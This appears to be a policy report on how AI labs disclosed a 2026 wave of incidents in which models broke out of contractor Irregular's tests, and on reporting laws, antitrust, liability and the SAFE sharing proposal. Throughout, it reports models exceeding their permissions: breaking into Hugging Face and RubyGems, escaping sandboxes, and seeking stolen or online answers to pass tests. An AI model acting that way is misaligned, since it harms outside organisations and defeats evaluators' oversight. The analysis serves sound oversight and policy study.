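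By delaying, Google also withheld evidence that might have helped it. Gemini stopped in all three cases, unlike Claude Opus 4.7, and researchers could have studied the difference if Google had published transcripts.

### The four reactions compared

| Lab | Self-check | Distancing | Disparagement | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reviewed 141,006 runs after OpenAI's disclosure | Listed four differences from OpenAI's case | None in its post, though the list is unflattering to OpenAI | Published its findings, told Irregular, urged other labs to check |
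| OpenAI | Reviewed its models' activity after its own incident | Separated the Irregular case from Hugging Face and from ordinary use of its models | None in its notices | Reported software flaws, published a technical report, planned to convene other labs |
| Meta | Announced none beyond its investigation of the incident | Stressed the similarity, and blamed Irregular's set-up | None in its statement | Promised a retrospective |
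| Google | Announced none | Pointed out that its model had stopped and done no harm | None in its statement | Worked privately with Irregular |

Only Anthropic publicly reported a self-check in the strict sense. OpenAI's review was broader and lasted longer, but it followed OpenAI's own failure. Meta and Google may have searched all their tests after 21 July without announcing it. If they did, they either missed the incidents that Irregular reported to them or have not mentioned finding them.

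None of the four labs attacked another in its statements, although Altman and Amodei had criticised each other freely in the spring. Professional restraint may explain some of this, but the labs were also in the same position as the carmakers that shared Toyota's accelerator pedal. By the end of July, each lab knew that its own model had broken into somebody's systems, and that Irregular knew about the others. Anthropic found its own incidents only three days after OpenAI's disclosure, so it had very little time to criticise OpenAI before learning of them.

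According to TechSpot, none of the companies publicly apologised either. The research on car recalls gives some support for not apologising, but it also supports publishing the facts quickly.

### Two cases that outsiders reported

On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that models had also acted against real people and organisations during its tests in late July. The institute had given the models internet access on purpose, so these actions were unrelated to the fault at Irregular. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

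OpenAI could have used those figures against Anthropic, but it wrote only that the other cases involved "another lab". It lost little by holding back, since the institute itself had named Mythos 5 and the comparison was weaker than it looked. The institute attributed the 19 actions to "a few connected behaviors", so 17 does not mean 17 independent failures. Anthropic responded by calling for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely.

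The institute's findings weaken the case for the optimism in Anthropic's post of five days earlier, because they show that closing one contractor's open connection did not remove the danger. They do not contradict Irregular's results, since Mythos 5 was not the model that had stopped in Irregular's tests.

Another case concerned Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Frontier Security, an American start-up, found that the model had reached a public website during a test and looked for the answers there. The Star's *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* (2026) carried Bloomberg's report on 7 August. Moonshot did not immediately comment. Nobody reported that Kimi K3 had broken into another organisation. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* describes a dispute over whether the test was properly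 closed off.

Frontier Security did not need Moonshot's permission to test Kimi K3 because the model is open-weight. Outsiders can expose faults in an open-weight model even if its developer stays silent, but the developer has less power to correct those faults.

### Open models as a remedy

Supporters of open models found a good example in Hugging Face, which had used such models to investigate the attack. That summer Nvidia led the formation of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which promoted open models and launched without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued for openness in OpenAI's notice of 21 July, where he wrote that AI safety would not be solved by "any single company working in secret".

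Nvidia, which used the incident to argue for spreading models widely, also had a commercial interest in that outcome. It sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and it is better off with many customers than with a few powerful ones. The closed labs had the opposite interest, and OpenAI used the incident to warn about the spread of models. In its August account, it said that many outside models, "including open-source ones", would soon be capable of similar attacks.

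The alliance was more than a marketing exercise, since it also put forward the SAFE proposal for pooling reports of AI incidents. But three of the labs involved in these incidents are not members, whether by their choice or the alliance's, so it starts without the firms that have the most to report.

### Pausing, and saying that no pause is needed

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It had already shut down the research model mainly responsible for the break-in. By 26 August some work was resuming, but OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said the risks would require the whole industry's attention.

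Union Carbide's chairman had said something similar about Bhopal, and OpenAI had the same motive to spread the blame. But by August OpenAI had a much stronger case than he did, because models from three competitors had also broken into outside systems, although only two of those competitors had admitted it.

Anthropic said that it did not need to pause. In context, this distanced it from OpenAI and came close to disparagement, because a company that needs no pause sounds safer than one that does. On 1 September, Anthropic disclosed that it had made partial pauses. It had already reported stopping all its cyber tests on 23 July. It could fairly argue that a partial pause differs from OpenAI's, but customers who had heard only the earlier claim would have got the wrong impression.

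Such comparisons create a bad incentive for labs to avoid pausing, or at least to avoid mentioning it. A pause already slows a lab's research, and OpenAI wrote of significant cost and delay to its own. If rivals also treat a pause as an admission that the lab was less safe, the lab has another reason to avoid one. The comparisons also favor labs that never look for problems, since those labs can truthfully say they have found no reason to pause.

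A lab that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. The statement "Pacing the Frontier" addressed this problem by asking for restraint from the whole industry. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* appears to discuss the same statement. It gives most of the credit to two organisations outside the labs, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, and dismisses as a conspiracy theory the idea that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind it.

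By mid-September Amodei, Altman and Musk had all supported calls for a slowdown, according to TechSpot. Their support is hard to interpret, because a market leader can welcome a rule that also stops others from catching up. Their support soon led to an antitrust suit. On 20 September OpenAI paused again, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October.

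### Pressure from Congress and customers

Members of Congress pressed Anthropic to report as openly as OpenAI had. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester's office published a letter to Meta dated 7 August, two days after Meta's disclosure, with questions about its containment, monitoring and procedure for approving tests with reduced safeguards.

Such comparisons can lead labs to report more, because each is measured against the lab that reveals most. A lab can also learn from them that disclosure leads to more questions. Google received none of this attention in August because no one in Congress knew it had anything to explain.

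There were also signs of contagion. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, told Osmonbekov that the incidents had eroded trust in frontier models generally and that customers were giving security more weight when choosing a supplier. The loss of trust would hurt every lab, while the attention to security could help whichever lab seemed safest. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would pause advanced AI development at every company until a federal regulator had set safety rules. The bill had other causes besides the testing incidents, but it resembles the Tylenol case, in which expected regulation apparently cost the other drug companies far more than the poisonings did.

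### Did later disclosers pay less?

A company may have a financial reason to let a rival announce a defect first. *Hiding in the Herd* (2022), a study by Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues of nearly half a century of American car recalls, found that about three quarters came in clusters. The fall in share price was up to 67% larger for the company that opened a cluster than for those that followed.

The AI disclosures look like such a cluster. OpenAI's notice on 21 July was followed by disclosures from Anthropic, OpenAI again and Meta between 30 July and 5 August. Meta presented the incident as another of a kind readers already knew, which fits the pattern well.

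But the timing of the announcements has an innocent explanation. One contractor had one fault and told its customers about it in the same few days, so the announcements would have come close together even if each lab had ignored the others. Anthropic and OpenAI each took six days to make theirs, which leaves little room for strategic delay. The AI Security Institute may also have influenced OpenAI's timing, because it told OpenAI about the other tests on 3 August and published its findings the next day. Covering both matters in one notice spared OpenAI a second round of bad news, but it was also the simplest way to explain them.

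It is harder to say which labs were harmed less, because share prices are a poor guide to how AI labs are faring. OpenAI received the most criticism, but its break-in was also the most serious, and the effect of the break-in's size on that criticism cannot be separated from the effect of its timing. In October, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed an inquiry and acknowledged subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs that had disclosed the most.

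However, Meta announced its incidents after two other labs and still received a letter from a senator within two days. Google announced last and drew a kind of criticism the others had avoided. TechSpot's headline said the company had "kept it quiet for months". If Google had wanted its announcement to draw little attention among the others, its best opportunity was the first week of August. It seems to have hoped instead never to announce the incidents at all.

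Herd behavior can also do some good. Anthropic might have found it harder to publish if OpenAI had not just disclosed something worse, and milder criticism of companies that disclose later may bring out incidents they would otherwise keep to themselves. The drawback is that one company has to go first and take the full criticism.

Internal records would be the best evidence of whether a lab was still investigating or just waiting to announce. If its engineers had found the cause and told the victims weeks before the announcement, the investigation does not explain the delay. The announcement's level of detail is weaker evidence. A lab that needed the time to investigate should have more to report, but Google's statement after seven weeks was much less detailed than Anthropic's after six days.

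With more incidents, researchers could compare disclosure delays to tell slow investigation from strategic waiting. If investigations cause the delays, complicated cases with many victims or several models should take longer to disclose. Labs that wait strategically should disclose soon after a rival's bad news, however simple the case. Researchers would have to exclude incidents that involve a common contractor and those in which a journalist forced the lab to disclose. This would rule out both Meta's and Google's cases, so the incidents at four labs in one summer can settle little.

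On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025, and announced a timetable for disclosing future ones. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company will publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, said the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no explicit standards for disclosure.

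The timetable is weakest for the kind of incident that mattered most in 2026. Complex cases involving third parties go onto a slower track, for which Fried and Sabin give no fixed limit, so the break-in at Hugging Face would probably have had no deadline. A timetable also covers only events that a lab knows about and recognises as incidents. In the same month, three outside researchers reported that in May OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and OpenAI had not disclosed it.

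## Reporting laws, antitrust and liability for AI labs

In the summer of 2026, American law mostly let labs decide what to disclose. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's AI safety law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Labs can face penalties under reporting laws for staying quiet about an incident, but speaking about it can bring costs under antitrust and liability law.

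### What California, New York and the EU require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result
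- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading control.

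New York adopted the same definitions for its RAISE Act through the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares both laws with one in Illinois.

The European Union's AI Act covers a wider range of harm. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report "serious incidents", and a voluntary code of practice explains how to comply.

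| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| What counts | The four types above | The same four types | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", which the code sets at 2 to 15 days |
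| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Officials must protect confidential information |
| What other labs may learn | Anonymised totals, yearly from 2027 | Anonymised totals and other relevant information, yearly from 2028 | No duty to pass on lessons |
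| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In both states, a lab that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422. Reporting* (2026), the 72-hour reporting period begins when the lab knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so delaying a formal finding does not extend the deadline.

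California's SB 53 fines only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for which a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller developers have the same duty to report, but SB 53 sets no fine if they fail to. The risk that employees will report a violation may do more than the fine to make labs comply. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical incidents if they tell the authorities that their lab has broken the law, so a lab can hide an incident only if all of them stay silent.

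China also has reporting rules, but they mainly concern unlawful content. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, notes that Chinese providers must remove such content and report it to the authorities.

### Why the break-in at Hugging Face fell outside the state laws

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applied California's definition to the incident a few days after OpenAI's announcement. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause about deception could apply. OpenAI's models had arguably deceived their developer by trying to pass a test with stolen answers, though they may just have used every means available. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception. But the incident also had to show a materially increased catastrophic risk,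 which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest condition to meet.

They mainly object that a lab often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or what its behaviour implies about future risk, until somebody has investigated. The law therefore makes reporting depend on knowledge that the report is meant to produce. They would rather require a report whenever an event is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or exposes a failure of safety or security. This would cover near misses, but labs would also report more events that turn out to be trivial.

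The European code comes closer to covering the break-in, because it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Commission could not yet impose fines in July, and because one of the models involved was unreleased, OpenAI could have disputed whether the duty applied.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request was in OpenAI's interest as well as the public's, because a stricter law would also require competitors that disclose less to report.

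On 18 November California published recommendations to expand incident reporting, require independent testing and let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. They are not yet law. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped their testing environments.

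Congress could still override the states. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a June House draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a September Senate draft that would also override state AI laws, but would create a federal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Neither draft had become law by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the Democrats' victory in the November elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. California and New York can each already let labs comply with state reporting rules by meeting an equivalent federal rule.

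### How little comes back to the industry

Under all these laws, a lab reports to a government, and other labs learn from the report only if the government shares information from it. California may send reports to its legislature and governor, state agencies and the federal government. New York may send them to other government bodies. Neither law instructs officials to warn other developers. NASA's analysts, by contrast, issue warnings when a pilot's report describes a danger that others could encounter.

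California's yearly summaries are a poor substitute for warnings between labs. If a lab reports an incident in February 2027, the state's summary will not include it until about January 2028. In July 2026, Anthropic's warning reached OpenAI through their shared contractor in two days. The summaries must also be anonymous and aggregated, and because there are so few labs, preserving anonymity may require officials to remove nearly everything an engineer could use.

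The reports may contain little that is useful to other labs. California and New York ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and whether it involved internal use of a model, but not for its cause. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders still needed to know about the Hugging Face case, including how well OpenAI had closed off the test, how it detected the breach, how long that took and whether there had been earlier signs. Another lab would want the same information to check its own systems.

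The European code requires much more. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a report must cover the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective actions. The lab then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The AI Office may therefore end up with the best collection of AI incident reports anywhere. Arnold and Llerena point out that the Act allows the Office to share information with authorities outside the EU under confidentiality agreements, but that would only inform another government rather than competing labs.

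Google's incidents show how reporting to the government differs from sharing information with other labs. If SB 53 had covered the incidents, Google would have had to tell California about them by mid-August, about five weeks before the Wall Street Journal reported them. Officials could have acted on Google's report, but it would have been confidential, so rival labs would have learned nothing more from it.

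### What competitors may tell each other

Labs can also share lessons directly, though their lawyers usually worry about antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts normally treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

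Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, doubts that genuine safety cooperation violates antitrust law and thinks courts would probably uphold most of it under the rule of reason. His analysis suggests roughly the following ranking.

| What labs exchange or agree | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The cause of an incident and how to fix it | Low | It prevents repeated mistakes and reveals little about prices or plans |
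| Methods for testing models | Low | It resembles joint research, which a 1993 law partly protects |
| Access to an unreleased model | Moderate | A rival may be able to infer commercial plans |
| Prices, launch dates or customer data | High | Firms can use these to coordinate instead of competing |
| An agreement to pause development | High | A court may treat it as a restriction of output |

A single incident report can contain information from several rows of the table. If an unreleased model caused the incident, a full account might reveal when the lab expects to finish training it. The lab can usually remove the schedule and still explain the fault.

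The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to judge joint research by the rule of reason. Firms that notify the government of a project can also limit any damages to the actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount. But the act excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead would add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and allow for review.

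The antitrust risk of a pause depends on how labs arrange it. Felstead applies antitrust law to four designs that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. A lab that decides on its own to pause has made no agreement, so it runs little risk. Labs that sign a contract to pause together run considerable risk. They have a somewhat better defence if they all hire the same auditor and promise to pause whenever any lab's model fails the auditor's tests. If a law orders them to pause, they do not violate antitrust law. OpenAI announced its pauses in August and September 2026 as its own decisions, which is the safest of these designs apart from a legal order.

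Companies have had less official guidance on cooperating with competitors since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew guidelines they had used since 2000. The guidelines presumed some cooperation lawful if the partners held no more than 20% of the market, or if at least three independent research efforts competed with theirs. Frontier labs would rarely have qualified, because there are so few of them.

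### The model of the 2015 cybersecurity law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already lets companies exchange signs of a cyber threat, defensive measures or help in dealing with an attack without violating antitrust law, as long as they do so for cybersecurity purposes. The act also bars lawsuits over the sharing itself.

A lab that warned rivals about the software flaw OpenAI's models had exploited would probably have had this protection, but a lab explaining why its chatbot flattered users would not. Felstead favours a similar protection for AI, and cites a draft bill from the Law Reform Institute that would exempt exchanges made to prevent, investigate or reduce a "frontier model risk".

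The 2015 act's future is uncertain. Congress first set it to expire in September 2025 and then renewed it for short periods. The House draft of June 2026 would extend it through fiscal year 2035. A lab has to check that the latest renewal is still in effect before relying on the exemption, so the act is better as a model for a new law than as the basis for a permanent exchange between labs.

### The slowdown lawsuit and the request for a waiver

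On 4 September 2026, three state legislators, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called on the leading AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Two weeks later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They claimed that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

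The subscribers will need to show that the companies agreed. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat tacit coordination, in which firms watch one another and act alike, as a violation of Section 1. Public support for the same policy from several executives is weak evidence of an agreement, and companies are generally allowed to lobby together for new laws. Private messages about who would slow down, and when, would be much stronger evidence.

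Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, but OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. The labs' conduct supports Altman when it comes to sharing lessons from incidents. They signed the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement in March 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer, and Anthropic told their contractor about its incidents in July 2026, all without a waiver. Amodei has a better case for talks about a joint pause, which carry real legal risk.

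In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of those who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption can protect harmful deals along with useful ones, and guidance is quicker to issue and correct. But guidance binds only the agencies that issue it. Felstead had warned that private plaintiffs could still sue, and private plaintiffs brought the September case.

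Even a lawsuit that fails can discourage cooperation, because it costs money and makes company lawyers cautious about any meeting with a rival. A lab that doesn't want to share information can also use the legal risk as a respectable excuse. That excuse is weak if the lab is only asked to explain an open internet connection, which is among the safest topics for competitors to discuss, according to Felstead's analysis.

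### How others can use a frank report

A plaintiff who sues a lab can demand its internal documents and use its own statements as evidence. American evidence rules bar the plaintiff from citing a later repair as proof of negligence, because firms might otherwise leave dangers uncorrected. Many courts do not extend this protection to the investigation that found the fault. A lab that fixes a fault without recording its cause can therefore be better protected than one that records it.

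Companies often try to keep such findings secret by having their lawyers commission the investigation, but this does not always work. After a 2019 data breach at Capital One, a court ordered the bank to give a security firm's report to customers who were suing it, even though lawyers had requested the work. The bank had shared the report with regulators and dozens of employees. Sharing a legally protected analysis with rivals would usually end its protection too, so labs have a reason to share only the technical facts and withhold the reasoning about what went wrong.

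The confidentiality rules in California and New York do not solve this problem, because they keep the public from obtaining the government's copy but a plaintiff can still ask the lab for its own. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, the RAISE Act does not let private individuals sue over a violation but leaves their other legal remedies intact. New York's office must also consider sending each report to the attorney general, who can seek a penalty from the lab. NASA, by contrast, removes a pilot's name before the regulator can see an ordinary report.

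Under SB 53, a large lab can also be fined for failing to follow its own published safety framework, and an honest account of an incident may reveal such a failure. Fortune reported in February 2026 that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating the law, in a dispute that involved OpenAI's own safety report on its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it had complied. A careful lawyer might advise a lab to promise less in its framework and give less detail about incidents.

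The largest current test is the FTC's inquiry into possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the subpoenas sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, and that Anthropic warned of significant costs and possible changes to how it designs its models.

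The FTC is relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. To show deception, it can compare what a company told customers about safety with what happened, which a detailed incident report describes. But the inquiry does not prove that the FTC is punishing openness, because Anthropic and OpenAI are obvious targets given their size, and both had serious incidents.

### Whether the law should protect reports

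Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. In the invented market of three labs, lab A gained 0.1 by explaining its incident to lab B. Suppose the written explanation also makes A two percentage points more likely to lose a lawsuit that would cost it 10. The expected cost of 0.2 exceeds the gain, so A keeps quiet, even though the explanation would save the public 2. A safe harbour that kept the explanation out of court would remove this cost.

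However, the risk of paying damages also gives labs a reason to prevent incidents. If victims cannot use the best evidence of what went wrong, a negligent lab may avoid paying for harm it caused and spend less on prevention. A lab could also put its most damaging facts into a protected report and then argue that nobody may use them.

Lawmakers can reduce this danger by protecting the report but not the facts in it. A 2005 American law does this for hospitals. The analyses of medical errors that hospitals send to approved safety organisations are confidential and mostly cannot be used in court, but patients can still obtain their medical records. An equivalent law for AI labs would shield a lab's written analysis but let plaintiffs obtain the original logs. Aviation's waiver is also limited, since it does not cover crimes or accidents. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the SAFE proposal offer no such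 protection.

Nobody has measured how much liability affects what AI labs disclose. Anthropic and OpenAI published their incidents in July and August 2026 without a safe harbour, so the lack of one does not always prevent disclosure. Google had no more protection than they did and stayed silent for longer, but it did not cite fear of lawsuits. A safe harbour would probably affect how much detail a lab reports more than whether it admits an incident that its victims or contractor already know about.

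### What a share listing would change

Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to sell shares to the public. A company must first file a registration statement describing its business and risks. If the statement leaves out something important, investors who bought the shares can sue, and the company can be liable even if it did not mean to mislead them. Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November contains safety information, including the fact that the company had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research.

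A company that stays silent about a fault resembling a rival's can face shareholder lawsuits, as a case from 2018 shows. While Facebook was being criticized over the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's misuse of its users' data, Google found that a fault in its own social network, Google+, had exposed private information. Google staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators and draw attention to Google alongside Facebook. Google fixed the fault but kept quiet until the Wall Street Journal reported it that October. Shareholders sued Google's parent company, Alphabet, arguing that its filings had described such faults only as a possibility when the company already knew of a real one. In 2021 an appeals court let part of the case go ahead, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle.

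Securities law requires a company to tell investors only what is important to them. A near miss that cost the company nothing may not meet that test, even if other labs could learn a great deal from it. Lawyers also tend to write risk warnings in general terms, which protect the company without explaining any particular fault. Going public also gives a lab a new reason to fear disclosure, because shareholders often sue when bad news lowers the share price.

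A listed lab would also need to take more care when sharing information privately. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so some members of the Frontier Model Forum partly own rival labs that would be reporting to them. American rules restrict companies from giving important news to selected shareholders before everyone else, but make an exception for recipients who agree to keep it confidential. A listed lab could therefore still warn its rivals if they had signed a confidentiality agreement and did not trade on the news.

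## Proposals of 2026 for sharing AI incidents

The reporting laws require labs to report incidents to a government, which has no duty to warn other labs. During 2026, companies, researchers and an industry body proposed ways to share the lessons with rivals more directly. Few of these schemes had begun operating by December, so any assessment has to rely mostly on their design.

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) list seven choices that the designer of such a scheme has to make:

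- its policy goal, such as learning from mistakes or enforcing rules
- who submits reports and who receives them
- which types of incident it covers
- how far the risk must have materialised, from a near miss to actual harm
- whether anyone enforces reporting
- whether reporters stay anonymous
- what happens after a report arrives

These choices depend on one another. Voluntary, anonymous reports suit NASA, which wants pilots to admit mistakes, while compulsory reports that name the company suit a regulator looking for defective cars. If an organization asks for reports of embarrassing near misses, as NASA does, but doesn't protect the people who report them, it may receive few.

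### What SAFE would ask of its members

The most detailed proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, published a draft for comment on 4 August. According to the foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), the contributors came from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat, Hugging Face and other members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that Nvidia had launched eight days earlier to promote open models.

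Under the draft, a member would report an incident if an AI system got into another organisation's system without permission or breached confidential information. It would also report certain near misses, and any system that kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission. A company may explain that it believed the environment was simulated, but this belief "does not remove the duty to report it", according to a rule quoted in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Anthropic would still have had to report the events of that summer, even though it had told its models they were in a simulation.

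Members would have to preserve evidence, including prompts, records of each step an agent took, and the permissions and credentials it held. They would notify affected organisations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours of a credible exposure of their data. They would also send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. They would publish a preliminary account within 30 days, when appropriate, and an update on their repairs within 90. Cybersecurity Dive adds that the public account would be "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and a company could probably cite at least one of these in any serious case.

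SAFE would study the reports for recurring failures and turn them into advice for other companies, such as tests, detection rules and recommended settings. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) describes a review that covers human operators and suppliers as well as the model. Part of the review is checking whether an outside partner, such as a cloud or evaluation company, had undermined a control the member was relying on. This fairly describes what went wrong at Irregular, the labs' testing contractor. For cases where a model reaches real systems by mistake, the draft already lists possible remedies, such as blocking internet access unless someone has approved it and stopping an agent automatically when it is unclear what the agent may do.

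### How SAFE differs from NASA's system

Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that SAFE was modeled on NASA's aviation reporting system. He compared the software that runs an agent, and can monitor everything the agent does, to a flight recorder. In aviation, NASA collects people's own accounts, while the NTSB uses flight recorders to investigate accidents. SAFE would do both, asking a company for a candid account of its mistake and for the records that could prove the company negligent.

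Unlike NASA's system, SAFE has no formal safe harbour, so reporting an incident would give a member no new defence against regulators or lawsuits. Anyone who sued the member could also demand the evidence it had agreed to preserve. Julien Soriano, one of Nvidia's security chiefs, told Axios there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. But security teams are used to exchanging information about attackers, and SAFE would mostly need companies to describe their own failures.

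The draft would also invite government agencies as "non-controlling observers". This might help because officials could warn companies outside SAFE, but members might become cautious if an agency that could fine them could also read their reports.

The Linux Foundation describes the scheme as focused on learning, not blame or enforcement. A member that did not share an incident would therefore seem to risk little more than damage to its reputation if someone found out.

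### SAFE's members and missing labs

The alliance behind SAFE launched with more than 35 partners and had more than 120 member organisations by 11 August. StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* lists some of their competitors as partners, including Thinking Machines Lab and SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI, the lab behind Grok, had stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum when it was called xAI.

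On 2 September Nvidia handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* describes the move as an attempt to keep a single vendor from steering the alliance. The Stack reported at the time that OpenAI and Anthropic had still not joined. The alliance's web page *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments, and the exchange does not appear to have started taking reports since.

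The move answers the objection that Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who would be reporting. Another objection remains, because several of the companies that drafted SAFE sell security products, and some of its recommendations could increase demand for them. The recommendations may still be good, but someone who doesn't sell security products should check them.

Techzine lists all three labs among the backers of Akrites, another Linux Foundation project, so they are not avoiding the foundation itself. Akrites coordinates fixes for weaknesses in critical open-source software, which a lab can report without admitting any fault of its own. The labs may also have stayed out of the alliance because it campaigns for open models, which compete with theirs.

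SAFE could also learn about incidents from members other than AI labs. Under its draft, companies that use AI, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure could join. A bank whose Claude-based agent went wrong could report the incident and supply its own logs, and a victim such as Hugging Face could report an attack. But neither would know what happened in a lab's tests before a model's release, where all the incidents at Irregular took place.

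### The Irregular fault under SAFE's timetable

SAFE did not exist when the labs learned that their models had broken into real systems during Irregular's tests, but the dates of those incidents show what its rules would have changed. The table is based on the assumptions that each deadline runs from the day the lab learned of its own case and that Meta and Google, which heard in late July, heard on the same day as OpenAI.

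| Lab | Learned of its case | Confidential report due | Public account due, when appropriate | What the public actually got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 July | 30 July | 23 August | Anthropic's account, 30 July |
| OpenAI | 29 July | 4 August | 28 August | OpenAI's notice, 4 August |
| Meta | Late July | About 4 August | About 28 August | Confirmation after a press report, 5 August |
| Google | Late July | About 4 August | About 28 August | Confirmation after a press report, 18 September |

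Anthropic and OpenAI each told the public on the day SAFE would have required only a confidential report, so thirty days is a generous limit for a fault this simple. Meta also confirmed its incident well within the limit, though journalists had already reported it. Meta gave no date for its promised retrospective, but SAFE would have set a deadline for at least a preliminary version.

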